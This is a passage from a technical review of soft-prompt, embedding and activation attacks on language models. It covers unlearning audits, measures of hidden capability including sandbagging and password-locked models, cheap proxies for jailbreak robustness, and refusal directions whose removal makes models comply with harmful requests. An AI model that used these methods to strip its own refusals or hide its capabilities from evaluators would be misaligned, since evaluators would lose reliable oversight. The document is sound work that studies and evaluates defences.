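$$a_{\text{answer}}=A(\theta,x,c)\qquad\text{and}\qquad a_{\text{opening}}=A(\theta,x,y)$$

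If someone changed the name of Harry's godfather in the answer key and left the model alone, Chen and colleagues' optimiser would find a soft token that produced the new name. Schwinn and colleagues' optimiser never uses the key, so it would find the same soft tokens and the model would still reply "Sirius Black". Chen and colleagues could therefore have injected the answer through the soft token, whereas the model in Schwinn and colleagues' test must have recalled it.

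Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, use a similar thought experiment to define successful unlearning. If unlearning truly removes the year the World Health Organization was founded, the resulting parameters should be the same, apart from random variation, as they would have been if the year were 1949 instead of 1948. Formally, the mutual information between the parameters after unlearning and the answer should be zero. By that standard, a model that can still produce "Sirius Black" after an attack with no access to the name has not unlearned it.

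Chen and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to any audit that optimises for the complete answer, including their own. It doesn't overturn Schwinn and colleagues' Harry Potter result, which Chen and colleagues cite as an example of the attacks they criticise. That result has other weaknesses. The comparison with the original model is unfair, and the keyword test accepts garbled replies. GPT-4 also presumably had access to the answers when it wrote the openings, so the openings may contain hints that a manual check would miss, such as a plural verb. These weaknesses make the 30.9% hard to interpret, but they don't explain how the model produced "Hogsmeade".

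The distinction also matters for harmful requests. An attacker who optimises for a full set of instructions must already have them, so success does not show what the model knows. Affirmative targets avoid this problem. But Chen and colleagues point out that a partial answer might be enough to draw out the rest, which would help someone who roughly knows what a developer has removed. An audit based on partial answers would mix injection and recall, and its designers would have to work out how much of the information they had supplied themselves.

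An attack optimised on some answers and tested on others is a harder case. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, examine an attack of this kind that uses hard tokens. Its 100-token prefix, optimised on fewer than ten examples, raised an unlearned model's accuracy to nearly 55% on about 1,300 four-option biology questions. They calculate that this many correct choices amount to

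$$1{,}300\times\log_2 4\times0.55\approx1{,}430\ \text{bits}$$

and that the prefix can hold about 1,500, so in principle it could contain the answers.

The prefix has enough room, but it is hard to see how the answers would have got into it, since the optimiser worked from fewer than ten questions and had no direct access to the other answers. The estimate is also generous about how much a prefix can control. Fort found that hard tokens needed about eight input bits for each output bit on a small model. At that rate, 1,500 bits would fix about 180 bits of output, or roughly 90 of the 1,300 answers. This is only a rough check, because Fort measured control over one fixed output, not choices spread over many prompts.

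Feng and colleagues support their estimate with an experiment. They trained a small Llama model on the test questions until it had memorised them, optimised a prefix on that model using seven questions, and then gave the prefix to the original model, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They conclude that the prefix had injected knowledge. It could also have made the model better at picking an option letter. Another of their results supports this explanation, because on an unlearned model the attack helped a great deal when the model had to choose a letter, but very little when the researchers scored the text of each option. Repeating the experiment with a prefix from a model that had memorised wrong answers would help to decide between the two explanations. If accuracy rose just as much, the prefix would be helping the model with the answer format rather than giving it knowledge.

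### Controls that could separate them

The dispute predates chat models, going back at least to 2021, when researchers used soft prompts to measure how many facts a language model had stored. Qin and Eisner (2021), in *Learning How to Ask*, got high scores this way and concluded that earlier work had underestimated models' knowledge. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, also got better scores from soft prompts, 48.6% against 42.2% for the best method using hard tokens, but asked whether the prompts had learned something from their training examples. A simple word-counting classifier, fitted to those examples without a language model, learned patterns such as that BMW makes the cars with "BMW" in their names, and got 24.6% of the test facts right.

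As a control, Zhong and colleagues optimised soft prompts on a model with random parameters, which contains no stored facts. The prompts still produced some correct answers, mostly by making the model always give the most common answer. The researchers then excluded every fact that such a model could learn to predict from the training examples. On the remaining facts, soft prompts scored 33.0%, hand-written prompts 24.3% and the hard-token method 26.7%. So the soft prompts both encoded information from the training examples and retrieved more facts from the model than the other prompts did.

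Deeb and Roger applied the same idea to unlearning. They randomly divided the supposedly forgotten facts into two groups that give no clues about each other, retrained the unlearned model on one group, and tested it on the other. The groups count as independent only if retraining on one doesn't improve accuracy on the other in a model that never knew either. They recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy on facts learned in the main training. The original model went through the same retraining, so this comparison is fairer than the Harry Potter one, although the accuracies still include lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions.

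Their attack changes the model's parameters, but the design would work equally well for soft tokens. It requires independent facts, though, and TOFU's may not be independent. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned a model on multiple-choice questions about some of TOFU's invented authors and found that accuracy also rose on questions about the others. An attack that optimises only for "Sure, the answer is" avoids that problem because it doesn't train on any answers.

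The experiment that would settle the TOFU result combines the two designs. It would use Schwinn and colleagues' fixed opening on Chen and colleagues' three kinds of model: never trained on the data, trained on it, and trained and then unlearned. Every model would get the same number of replies. If $S_0$, $S_1$ and $S_u$ are their scores under attack, the share of knowledge that survived unlearning in a form the attack can reach is

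$$R=\frac{S_u-S_0}{S_1-S_0}$$

Subtracting $S_0$ removes whatever the attack gains from restating the question, guessing or choosing the best of many replies. Neither team ran this comparison.

There are simpler ways to check whether a soft token is carrying an answer. One is to run the token without the question, as with the random strings, and see whether the answer still appears. Another is to run it on the model that never learned the answer. The results of Tarasov and colleagues suggest a third check, asking a follow-up question that requires using the fact. A model that has recalled who Harry's godfather is should also be able to output something true about him, whereas one reproducing an injected string probably couldn't.

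Researchers can also test for surviving knowledge without learned vectors. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) splits the unchanged text of a question into tokens in unusual ways, and reports that many of these versions still retrieve the original answer after editing or unlearning. Choosing among splits gives an attacker far less room to insert an answer than optimising a vector does. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) decodes a model's internal activations into words and tests whether those words predict later recovery of the knowledge. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) measures the knowledge left in a model's internal representations and finds that it correlates strongly with the success of two attacks, in models of up to 7 billion parameters. There would be little reason to expect this correlation if the attacks worked only by injecting the answer.

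### Whether anyone can read the vectors

So far, researchers mostly can't read a soft token to check whether it contains the answer. The vocabulary words nearest to it are usually meaningless, as with the brevity prompt described earlier. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that a soft token from one of its attacks lay relatively far from every vocabulary embedding, even though the attack limited the vector's size.

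Soft prompts may also not encode content in a consistent way. Tarasov and colleagues optimised vectors for the same text from the same starting point, changing only the step size, and got vectors almost at right angles to each other. Vectors with the same content can therefore look unrelated. Chen and colleagues tried to train a classifier to tell from a soft token whether its model had been trained on TOFU. The classifier could separate the tokens it was trained on, but its results on tokens from unlearned models were unclear.

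How a soft prompt is trained affects how readable it is. *Contextualized soft prompts are interpretable* compares two ways of training four soft tokens to imitate a simple instruction. The usual way puts the soft tokens alone in front of the user's message. When asked what a brevity prompt trained this way meant, a small Gemma model gave muddled replies such as "Rewrite". When asked about a prompt that made it answer in Spanish, it gave its descriptions in Spanish. The other way trains the soft tokens inside short phrases such as "Be ___" or "Please ___", so that they have to fill the place of a word. The model then described them correctly, as "Be concise" and "Please respond in Spanish", and these tokens imitated the brevity instruction slightly better than the ones trained alone.

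The soft prompt trained in phrases also brought the model's activations closer to those produced by the written brevity instruction. The written instruction activated 532 identifiable features in one layer. The ordinary soft prompt shared 5 of them, and the one trained in phrases shared 36. That is still only 7%, so the model processes the soft prompt and the written instruction quite differently even when it describes the soft prompt correctly. The descriptions were less reliable for a dramatic literary style that has no simple name. Some named real authors, and others named characters that the model had made up.

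An attacker has no reason to train soft tokens in this readable form, but an auditor could do so and then ask the model what they mean. *Interpretable soft prompt tuning via self-verbalization* (2026), a shorter account of the same project, adds a prompt that makes the model give wrong answers, and the model could describe that prompt too. All of these prompts encode behaviors. An auditor looking for an injected answer would need to know whether a model can report a name or a date stored in a soft token, which the project did not test.

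## Soft prompts as a measure of hidden capability and robustness

Chen and colleagues' count of soft tokens did not show whether a model had ever learned an answer, because their optimiser worked towards one known answer at a time. Nordby, who first posted the idea in February 2024, uses a similar count but trains a single soft prompt to produce a behaviour across millions of tokens of data, then tests it on new data. That makes the count a better measure of hidden capability, although it also has problems. Two papers from 2025 instead test whether a low-compute attack on a model's vectors, activations or parameters predicts how well the model will resist text attacks.

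### Conditional distance and conditional saturation

Take a model $M$, a collection of task data $D$ and a soft prompt of $n$ tokens optimised on that data. Let $L(M,D,n)$ be the loss that remains, which measures how improbable the model finds each correct next token on average. Nordby defines conditional distance as the smallest number of soft tokens that brings the loss down to a threshold $T$:

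$$C(M,D,T)=\min_{n\in\mathbb N}\{n: L(M,D,n)\le T\}$$

A behaviour is "natural" to the model if a single soft token can elicit it, and far from natural if it takes many. If no number of soft tokens is enough, there may be no input that elicits the behaviour.

Nordby's tasks have no obvious value for $T$, so the paper mostly uses conditional saturation, the point at which one more soft token lowers the loss by no more than a small amount $\varepsilon$:

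$$S(M,D)=\min_{n\in\mathbb N}\{n: L(M,D,n)-L(M,D,n+1)\le\varepsilon\}$$

(The published formula has the subtraction the other way round, so any falling loss would meet the condition at once, but the description makes the intention clear.)

Nordby prefers soft prompts to fine-tuning because fine-tuning changes the model's internals and might add an ability the model didn't have. Nordby also argues that a model would struggle to hide its abilities from a soft-prompt search. A model that underperforms on purpose might fool a person writing prompts, but gradient descent, the method used to train the model, can also trace how each input number affects the output. This is plausible, although a gradient only shows which small change helps next, and the search can still get stuck. Nordby did not test the argument on a model with a deliberately hidden ability. Other researchers build such models by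 password locking, training a model to answer correctly only when the prompt contains a trigger. According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the most common way to recover what these models hide is still fine-tuning on a few correct answers.

### Repetition and chess

Most of Nordby's experiments use small Pythia models, with 70 million to 410 million parameters. The table shows the loss of the 160-million-parameter model on three tasks. In two, the model must repeat a particular string indefinitely, and in the third, it must predict the moves in recorded chess games.

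| Soft tokens | Repeat a one-token string | Repeat a nine-token string | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23.5 | 16.3 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 4.04 | 1.66 |
| 4 | 0.0007 | 1.92 | 1.41 |
| 16 | 0 | 0.370 | 1.20 |
| 64 | 0 | 0.004 | 1.01 |
| 256 | – | – | 0.944 |
| 512 | – | – | 0.922 |
| 1,024 | – | – | 0.910 |

With one soft token, the model gives the correct next token in the one-token string a typical probability of about 84%, and with four it is almost certain. The model evidently has the ability to repeat, and this ability is easy to elicit. But the soft prompt also supplies the string, so the result for nine tokens mixes a hidden ability (repeating) with injected content (what to repeat). Storage space is unlikely to be the obstacle, because Kuratov and colleagues encoded up to 80 tokens of prose in a single vector for this same model.

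The optimiser is the more likely obstacle. On the 410-million-parameter model, a prompt of 16 soft tokens left a loss of 1.40 for a five-token string but 0.557 for the nine-token one. A shorter string shouldn't be harder to produce, and Nordby attributes this result to unstable training. The measured distance is therefore an upper limit, since a better optimiser might succeed with fewer tokens.

In chess, the loss keeps falling as the number of soft tokens grows to 1,024, and the typical probability of the correct next token rises from 9% to 40%. Yet even the best-scoring model struggles to produce valid moves. Its output usually looks like chess notation, with a starting square and a destination square for each move, but sometimes drifts into unrelated text. Nordby thinks these models probably have no significant chess ability, and that the soft prompt repurposes parts of other machinery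 to improve surface features such as the format. Any improvement in prediction lowers the loss, and learning the notation improves prediction a lot.

The saturation point for chess also depends heavily on $\varepsilon$. On the 70-million-parameter model, each extra soft token lowers the loss by an average of 0.004 between 16 and 64 tokens, 0.0005 between 64 and 256, and 0.00006 between 256 and 512. The task therefore saturates at around 64 tokens with $\varepsilon=0.001$ and at around 256 with $\varepsilon=0.0001$. Nordby puts it at around 512. Saturation points are only comparable between tasks when $\varepsilon$ and the scale of the loss are the same.

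The optimiser also adjusted more parameters in the chess task than the number of soft tokens suggests. A separate small network computes each soft token from the two players' ratings, and training adjusts these networks instead of adjusting the vectors directly. For 1,024 soft tokens on the 160-million-parameter model, whose embeddings have 768 numbers, the networks have about 100 million trainable parameters in total. Having only two ratings as input limits what the networks can do, but the model still can't play chess after this much training.

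### Undoing chat training in TinyLlama

Nordby tried to undo the chat training of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, as a stand-in for jailbreaking. The soft prompts were optimised to make the chat version good at predicting ordinary web text again. Nordby also optimised soft prompts for the original pretrained version, because the web text differed from TinyLlama's training data and both versions could improve by adapting to it.

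| Soft tokens | Pretrained version | Chat version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3097 | 2.3342 | 0.0245 |
| 1 | 2.3423 | 2.3535 | 0.0112 |
| 4 | 2.2916 | 2.3071 | 0.0155 |
| 16 | 2.2863 | 2.2958 | 0.0095 |
| 64 | 2.2848 | 2.2935 | 0.0087 |

With 64 soft tokens, the gap shrank by nearly two-thirds. Nordby takes this as support for the view that fine-tuning is often shallow and that input alone can undo it.

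This result is weak evidence about refusal. The gap was small to begin with, since the chat version gave each correct token about 2.4% less probability than the pretrained version without the soft prompts and 0.9% less with them. A smaller gap also doesn't necessarily mean anything has recovered, because one soft token more than halved the gap while making both versions worse.

The larger problem is that web text seldom tests refusal. Suppose refusal training affects one token in 10,000 and raises the loss there by 5. The average loss rises by only 0.0005, so the gap could almost close while refusal survives completely. Nordby didn't measure an attack success rate, and the paper's evidence about behaviour is a handful of samples. In one, both models were given a malicious system message and a question about a cat. The original chat model gave friendly tips, and the soft-prompted version wrote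 that it wasn't interested in the cat. Nordby found the soft-prompted model more willing to engage in questionable behaviour, but being rude under a malicious instruction is very different from complying with a harmful request.

Schwinn and colleagues' universal attack is closer to the right experiment, because one soft token was usually enough to remove refusal phrases from Llama 2's replies to new requests. In Nordby's terms, the conditional distance to a reply without a refusal phrase is about one soft token, if the threshold is a success rate instead of a loss.

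### What training on a whole distribution rules out

The TinyLlama soft prompts could not have worked by storing answers. Kuratov and colleagues measured a capacity of roughly 2,200 bits per vector for a Llama model of about the same size, so 64 vectors could hold about 140,000 bits. That is less than 0.3% of the training data, 15.4 million tokens of web text that come to about 52 million bits at the model's own loss. Nordby also measured every loss on data from outside the training set. For example, the chess prompts were trained on games from November 2023 and tested on games from December, where stored moves would be of little use. By contrast, a soft token optimised for one fixed output can make a model produce even a random string.

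A soft prompt can still teach the model something general. A rule of chess notation takes few bits and helps with every game, including new ones. Sixty-four vectors could hold more than 30 copies of the program that Vergara-Browne and colleagues used to bring out a model's ability in school mathematics. Success with one or two soft tokens is therefore much better evidence of a hidden capability than success with hundreds. Zhong and colleagues' control, which runs the same optimisation on a model with random parameters, would also help. If the chess loss improved there too, that part of the improvement would come from the soft prompt.

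Theory sets only loose limits on what soft prompts can teach. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) proves that some transformer exists that a suitable prompt can steer to approximate any reasonably smooth function. It also constructs datasets that no prompt of any length can make a given single-layer transformer memorise. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025), a model that had learned to predict flips of coins with every possible bias could not become optimal for a mixture of just two coins, even with soft prompts. A prefix can make such a model more confident about one bias, but it can't split the model's belief between two. Changing the parameters can overcome this limit, so a failure with soft prompts doesn't show that fine-tuning would fail too.

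Bailey and colleagues (2023), in *Soft Prompting Might Be a Bug, Not a Feature*, add that soft prompts lie in different regions of the embedding space from ordinary text. A small conditional distance therefore doesn't mean that a user could produce the same behaviour by typing. Nordby accepts that soft prompts exploit the model, since the purpose is to use every means of control that the input offers.

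A newer use of soft prompts separates format from knowledge, which the chess experiment could not do. *Soft-Prompt Tuning for Fair and Efficient LLM Benchmark Evaluation* (Erkan, Boll and colleagues, 2026) applies it to pretrained models that know an answer but don't write it in the form a test requires. In a summary of the work, Erkan describes training 10 soft tokens for about 80 steps and scoring format and correctness separately. The share of replies in the right format rose to 90–100%, while the share with the right answer in any format stayed flat. The prompt is deliberately short and briefly trained, to leave too little room for learning the task. The chess results would have been much easier to interpret if Nordby had scored legal moves and good moves separately from notation.

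### Predicting expensive attacks from cheap ones

Testing a model against many text attacks takes a lot of computing time. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, looked for a test that would predict the result with less computation. Their full benchmark combined six text attacks, including GCG, and tried all 727 candidate prompts they produced for each of 300 harmful requests. A request counted as broken if two safety classifiers both flagged the reply to any of its 727 prompts.

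The team compared three tests that take little compute: an embedding attack; direct prompting, which sends the unchanged request once; and prefilling, which starts the model's reply with an agreeable opening. They made more than seven million attempts in all on 33 open-weight models. The appendix lists 24 published models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, several of them with special defences, plus checkpoints that the team saved while training defences into Llama 3. The paper describes all the models as having fewer than 10 billion parameters, but the list includes Phi-4, which has 14 billion.

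The abstract gives two headline figures, a linear correlation of 0.87 and a rank correlation of 0.94. Linear correlation measures how well a straight line predicts the ensemble's success rate from the cheap test's. Rank correlation ignores the sizes and compares only the order of the models:

$$r_s=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s positions in the two rankings, $N$ is the number of models and there are no ties.

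The 0.94 comes from direct prompting in the comparison across model families. Beyer and colleagues don't say in the text which test produced the 0.87, a linear correlation, but it must be the embedding attack. In the abstract they attribute the figures only to that attack and direct prompting, and they describe direct prompting's linear correlation across model families as small. They revised the figures to 0.86 and 0.97 for a later workshop version.

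So an unmodified request, sent once, ranked the models better than an optimised attack did. Kendall's $\tau$ is another rank statistic, and $(1+\tau)/2$ is the share of model pairs that a test puts in the right order. Direct prompting had a $\tau$ of 0.83, so it ordered about 92% of pairs correctly. The better of the other two tests, presumably the embedding attack, had a $\tau$ of 0.73, or about 87% of pairs.

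Direct prompting can rank models well and still be useless for predicting actual attack success rates. It succeeded on under 5% of requests for nearly all models, except those on which the ensemble succeeded almost every time. If direct prompting succeeds on 1% of requests for a model, the ensemble might succeed on a fifth of them or on most of them, so a linear fit can't predict the ensemble's rate from the direct rate. The embedding attack's success rates are higher and more evenly spread.

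The number of requests matters too. If a model complies with 1% of direct requests, a test with 50 requests will produce no successes 61% of the time, and one with 300 requests will produce none only 5% of the time. With few requests, many robust models tie at zero. Beyer and colleagues accordingly found that the embedding attack ranked models better than direct prompting did with fewer than 50 requests, and worse with more.

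The time saved also differs between tests. On a data-centre GPU, the ensemble took 1,731 seconds per request, direct prompting took about one second, and the embedding attack took about five. The abstract's "three orders of magnitude" is right for direct prompting, but the embedding attack is about 350 times faster than the ensemble.

Errors by the judges may affect both sides of these correlations. If the two classifiers together wrongly flag 0.1% of a model's replies, 52% of its requests will have at least one false success in 727 tries. The same classifiers judge the tests that need less compute, so a model whose style leads to more false flags could look weak on both, which would raise the correlation without reflecting robustness. *A Coin Flip for Safety* lists differences in models' writing styles among the reasons judges fail on replies to attacks. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial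 Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) shows how much judging can affect a ranking. Under a judge that used fixed rules, Llama 3 gave harmful replies to 16.8% of prompts and Llama 3.1 to 40.8%, but under a judge that assessed the content, the rates were 17.2% and 18.4%. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) warn that small datasets and unreliable judging can make fair comparisons impossible.

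### Predicting text attacks from changes to weights and activations

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) asked whether attacks on a model's internals can predict the success of text attacks that the evaluator doesn't have. They used eight unlearning methods, all meant to remove hazardous biology knowledge, to make 64 versions of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and added one version published by another team. They attacked each version in 11 ways, five of which used text. The other six, which they call tampering, changed the embeddings, changed the activations at an inner layer, deleted the least important parameters or fine-tuned the model (on harmless general text or on biology papers).

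Except for fine-tuning and parameter deletion, each attack had to find one addition or change that worked on all the multiple-choice questions. Che and colleagues required this to prevent attacks from forcing particular answers. An attack that met this requirement could still work partly by helping the model pick an option letter, as Feng and colleagues' results suggested.

The table shows accuracy on the hazardous biology questions for the best version from four of the methods. Guessing would give 25%.

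| Model | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3 | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| Trained to imitate someone without the knowledge (ELM) | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| Activations scrambled on hazardous text (RMU) | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| Activations rerouted on hazardous text (RR) | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| Trained to resist fine-tuning (TAR) | 28% | 29% | 36% |

Tampering restored most of the knowledge, although text attacks alone would suggest that rerouting had removed nearly all of it. Some of the fine-tuning used the papers the model was supposed to forget and might have retaught them. That can't fully explain the recovery, because one update on 64 extracts from non-hazardous biology papers raised accuracy by over 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. The method that resisted best had also damaged the model's general abilities so badly that its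 output often wasn't fluent.

Fine-tuning gave a cautious upper estimate of what text attacks could do. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning (updating all parameters or training a small add-on) matched or beat the best text attack. But this estimate did not always rank models in the same order as text attacks did. Text attacks recovered more from the scrambled model in the table than from the rerouted one (8 points against 2), while tampering recovered less (31 against 40). Gentler forms of tampering predicted text attack success better. Success rates for embedding attacks, inner-layer attacks, deleting parameters and fine-tuning on harmless text all correlated with those of text attacks.

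The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a text attack that most of the team had never seen. Fine-tuning still matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. The correlations weakened, and Che and colleagues name only parameter deletion and harmless fine-tuning as still clearly predictive. The embedding attack is not among them, which suggests that its earlier correlation was partly specific to the five text attacks. The results of those five attacks correlate closely with one another, at 0.78 to 0.97.

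The best-known result of the paper is that robustness seems to have few dimensions. Let $A_{ij}$ be the accuracy that attack $j$ recovers from model $i$. Three patterns were enough to approximate the whole table of results:

$$A_{ij}\approx\mu_j+\sum_{k=1}^{3}s_{ik}v_{kj}$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the average for attack $j$, $v_{kj}$ is how strongly pattern $k$ involves that attack, and $s_{ik}$ is how strongly model $i$ shows the pattern. The three patterns explain 89% of the variation. Che and colleagues infer that different attacks exploit related mechanisms.

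That inference may be too strong. They describe centring the data and giving more weight to better-unlearned models, but not putting the attacks on a common scale. If fine-tuning results have five times the standard deviation of a text attack's results, they contribute 25 times the variance. Three patterns could then explain 89% of the total variance while describing the text attacks poorly. The strongest pattern does separate fine-tuning on biology papers from everything else. The 65 models are also not independent, since most are snapshots from eight training runs.

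The evidence on refusal is much more limited. Che and colleagues attacked nine published versions of Llama 3, eight trained to refuse and one trained to comply with everything. Three patterns explained 96% of the variation, but this is less surprising given that nine models allow at most eight patterns. They found no clear correlation between tampering and the five text attacks, but tampering correlated well with a proprietary multi-turn attack. Both correlation results are weak evidence because the sample is so small.

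### Newer models and special defences

There is little reason to expect the correlations to be as strong for newer models, because scores on the simpler tests tend to bunch at one end of the scale. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* tested seven models and found that four of them gave no harmful replies to direct requests. Disguising the requests with ciphers, unusual characters or foreign languages drew harmful replies from all seven. Direct prompting therefore can't rank those four models. Even 300 refusals in a row are compatible with a true compliance rate of 1%, so separating very robust models would take thousands of requests or many sampled replies to each.

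A strong embedding attack can also break every model about equally often, in which case it can't show which is the most robust. Li and colleagues found that their in-place attack had nearly the same overall success rate on all four models they tested, while rates for rival attacks varied widely. On AdvBench, GCG had its highest success rate on Llama 2, where the in-place attack had its lowest, though four models are too few to estimate a correlation. A weaker attack may be more useful for predicting robustness.

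Training a model to resist embedding attacks improves its score on tests that use them, whether or not the model becomes more robust to text attacks. Choosing between checkpoints by that score has a similar effect. Beyer and colleagues included defended models, and results from the low-compute tests tracked those from the attack ensemble well as the team added a defence to Llama 3. But they ran the ensemble's attacks with the recommended settings and did not adapt them to the defence, so the correlation only covers attacks that aren't adapted. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) notes that such evaluations overestimate robustness, and that an embedding attack defeated circuit breakers, one of the defences in Beyer and colleagues' sample, after three modifications.

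To test the prediction convincingly, researchers would fit the relationship on existing models, apply it unchanged to a new model family and a new type of defence, and only then let attackers adapt to each model. The rough ranking would probably hold among undefended models with ordinary refusal training, but a good score would be much weaker evidence of robustness for a model trained against the low-compute test.

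## Where refusal sits inside the model

Success rates measure how often an attack stops a model from refusing, but not what changes inside the model. Researchers study those changes by examining activations, the numbers a model computes for each token at each layer. If refusal depends on a small part of these activations, an attack could disable it without affecting the model's other abilities, as the thin-layer hypothesis predicts. Some of the evidence is causal, because researchers changed the activations and the model's behaviour changed too. The rest is correlational, meaning that a pattern in the activations accompanies refusal but may not cause it.

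### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran 13 open-weight chat models, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. They recorded the activations at the template tokens, the special tokens that follow a request and mark the start of the model's turn. If $x_i^{(l)}(t)$ is the activation at position $i$ and layer $l$ for request $t$, the difference between the two averages is

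$$r_i^{(l)}=\frac1{128}\sum_{t\in\text{harmful}}x_i^{(l)}(t)-\frac1{128}\sum_{t\in\text{harmless}}x_i^{(l)}(t)$$

Averaging cancels much of what is specific to single requests and keeps what separates the two groups. Each position and layer gives one candidate vector, and the team used 64 further requests to choose the candidate that controlled refusal best with the fewest side effects. The chosen vector $r$ is the model's refusal direction. With $\hat r$ as the same vector scaled to length 1, the two interventions are

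$$x'=x-\hat r\,(\hat r^{\top}x)\qquad\text{and}\qquad x'=x+r$$

The first intervention removes the component of each activation along the refusal direction, at every layer and token. In a 4,096-dimensional activation, the 4,095 dimensions perpendicular to it stay unchanged. The second adds the refusal direction at a single layer.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests before the direction was removed. Removing it sharply reduced refusals and produced unsafe answers, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests, which shows that the direction has a causal effect on refusal. For example, when asked for the health benefits of yoga, a Gemma model with the direction added replied that the information could be dangerous.

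The team also built the removal into the models' parameters and tested their general abilities. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 scored 90.8% on school mathematics, compared with 91.2% before the edit. Other scores in mathematics, science and general knowledge also barely changed, though accuracy on a test of common misconceptions fell consistently. For ordinary abilities, this is good evidence for the thin-layer hypothesis. It doesn't show that the answers to harmful requests were correct. The flawed-code experiment by Carleo and colleagues is a better test of that.

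Removing the direction did not always prevent refusal. On HarmBench, the edited 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 complied with 79.9% of requests without a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer), but only 22.6% with its default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Evidently, something other than this direction can also make Llama 2 refuse.

Arditi and colleagues also tested how an added suffix affects the refusal direction. They ran the smallest Qwen model on each of 128 harmful requests with no suffix, with an optimised suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations stayed close to the refusal direction with the random suffix but resembled those for harmless requests with the optimised one. With the optimised suffix, the eight attention heads that contributed most to the direction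 also shifted their attention from the request to the suffix.

The random suffix is a useful control because it rules out the possibility that any extra tokens would have had the same effect. But the experiment doesn't prove that the adversarial suffix worked by suppressing the direction, since it could have caused the suppression and the compliance separately. Adding the direction back while the suffix was in place would have tested this. The inference is still reasonable, because the removal experiments show that suppressing the direction is often enough for compliance. However, the evidence comes from one model and one adversarial suffix, and the team did not examine soft tokens, end-of-sequence tokens or noise.

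### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by gradient descent instead of taking averages. Their loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal L=\lambda_{\text{abl}}\mathcal L_{\text{abl}}+\lambda_{\text{add}}\mathcal L_{\text{add}}+\lambda_{\text{ret}}\mathcal L_{\text{ret}}$$

The first part is low when removing the direction makes the model answer harmful requests, the second when adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones, and the third when removing it leaves harmless replies unchanged. The weights $\lambda$ set the balance. The team then looked for whole regions of such directions, of the form

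$$\mathcal R_N=\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i b_i:\ \lambda_i\ge0\Big\}\setminus\{0\}$$

where the $b_i$ are vectors at right angles to one another and the $\lambda_i$ are now mixing weights. This is a cone with $N$ dimensions, and every direction inside it should control refusal. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, though the weakest directions in a cone got worse as they added dimensions.

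Even when two directions were at right angles, removing one often weakened the other in later layers. The team therefore searched for directions that keep their strength at every layer when another is removed, and found several. Each new direction was generally less effective than the last, but removing four or more together from a small Gemma 2 worked better than removing the original refusal direction.

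This is causal evidence that several directions can control refusal. It is less clear whether the model ordinarily uses all of them, because an optimiser may find a direction that works even though no normal input activates it. The training targets also came from adding or removing the original refusal direction, so every new direction was trained to reproduce that direction's effects.

Wollschläger and colleagues tested whether text could suppress one of the independent directions by using GCG to find suffixes that both suppressed it and made an agreeable opening likely. The suffixes suppressed the direction and broke refusal on 36% of requests, about as often as removing the direction itself. Added tokens can therefore affect more than the original refusal direction. It is uncertain how much of the 36% is due to the suppression, since the suffixes were also optimised for the agreeable opening.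 Korznikov and colleagues broke refusal with harmless-concept vectors that had almost no overlap with the refusal direction, which also suggests that refusal can be broken in several ways.

Refusals for different reasons also have different directions. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) computed directions for 11 kinds of refusal, including crime, professional advice, and questions with missing information. The cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Adding almost any of them raised refusals of harmful and harmless requests together, and the choice of direction mainly affected the style of the refusal. The team compares this to a single control knob. However, at the strengths used in their main results, most directions made the models refuse nearly everything,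 so differences between directions are hard to see. One exception was the direction for incomplete questions, which left an older Qwen model refusing about half of the requests, as it had before.

Removing the directions revealed larger differences. Removing the general safety direction eliminated only 12.5% of refusals in a mixed pool on Qwen, 14.1% on Llama 3 and 1.8% on Gemma 2. Removing a direction computed from all 11 kinds of refusal eliminated 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Joad and colleagues infer that the kinds of refusal share a common core. They also write that removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety topics, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% on Gemma 2 unless the pool contained few such requests.

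So the "single direction" of the 2024 paper is better understood as one effective way to control refusal than as the only place where the model represents it. An attack might succeed while leaving that direction largely intact, and a monitor that tracked only that direction would miss that attack. This is also a reason for adversarial training to cover several refusal features.

### Registering harm without refusing

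The refusal direction could encode that a request is harmful or only that the model should decline it. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to separate the two in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. They read the activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last template token before the reply.

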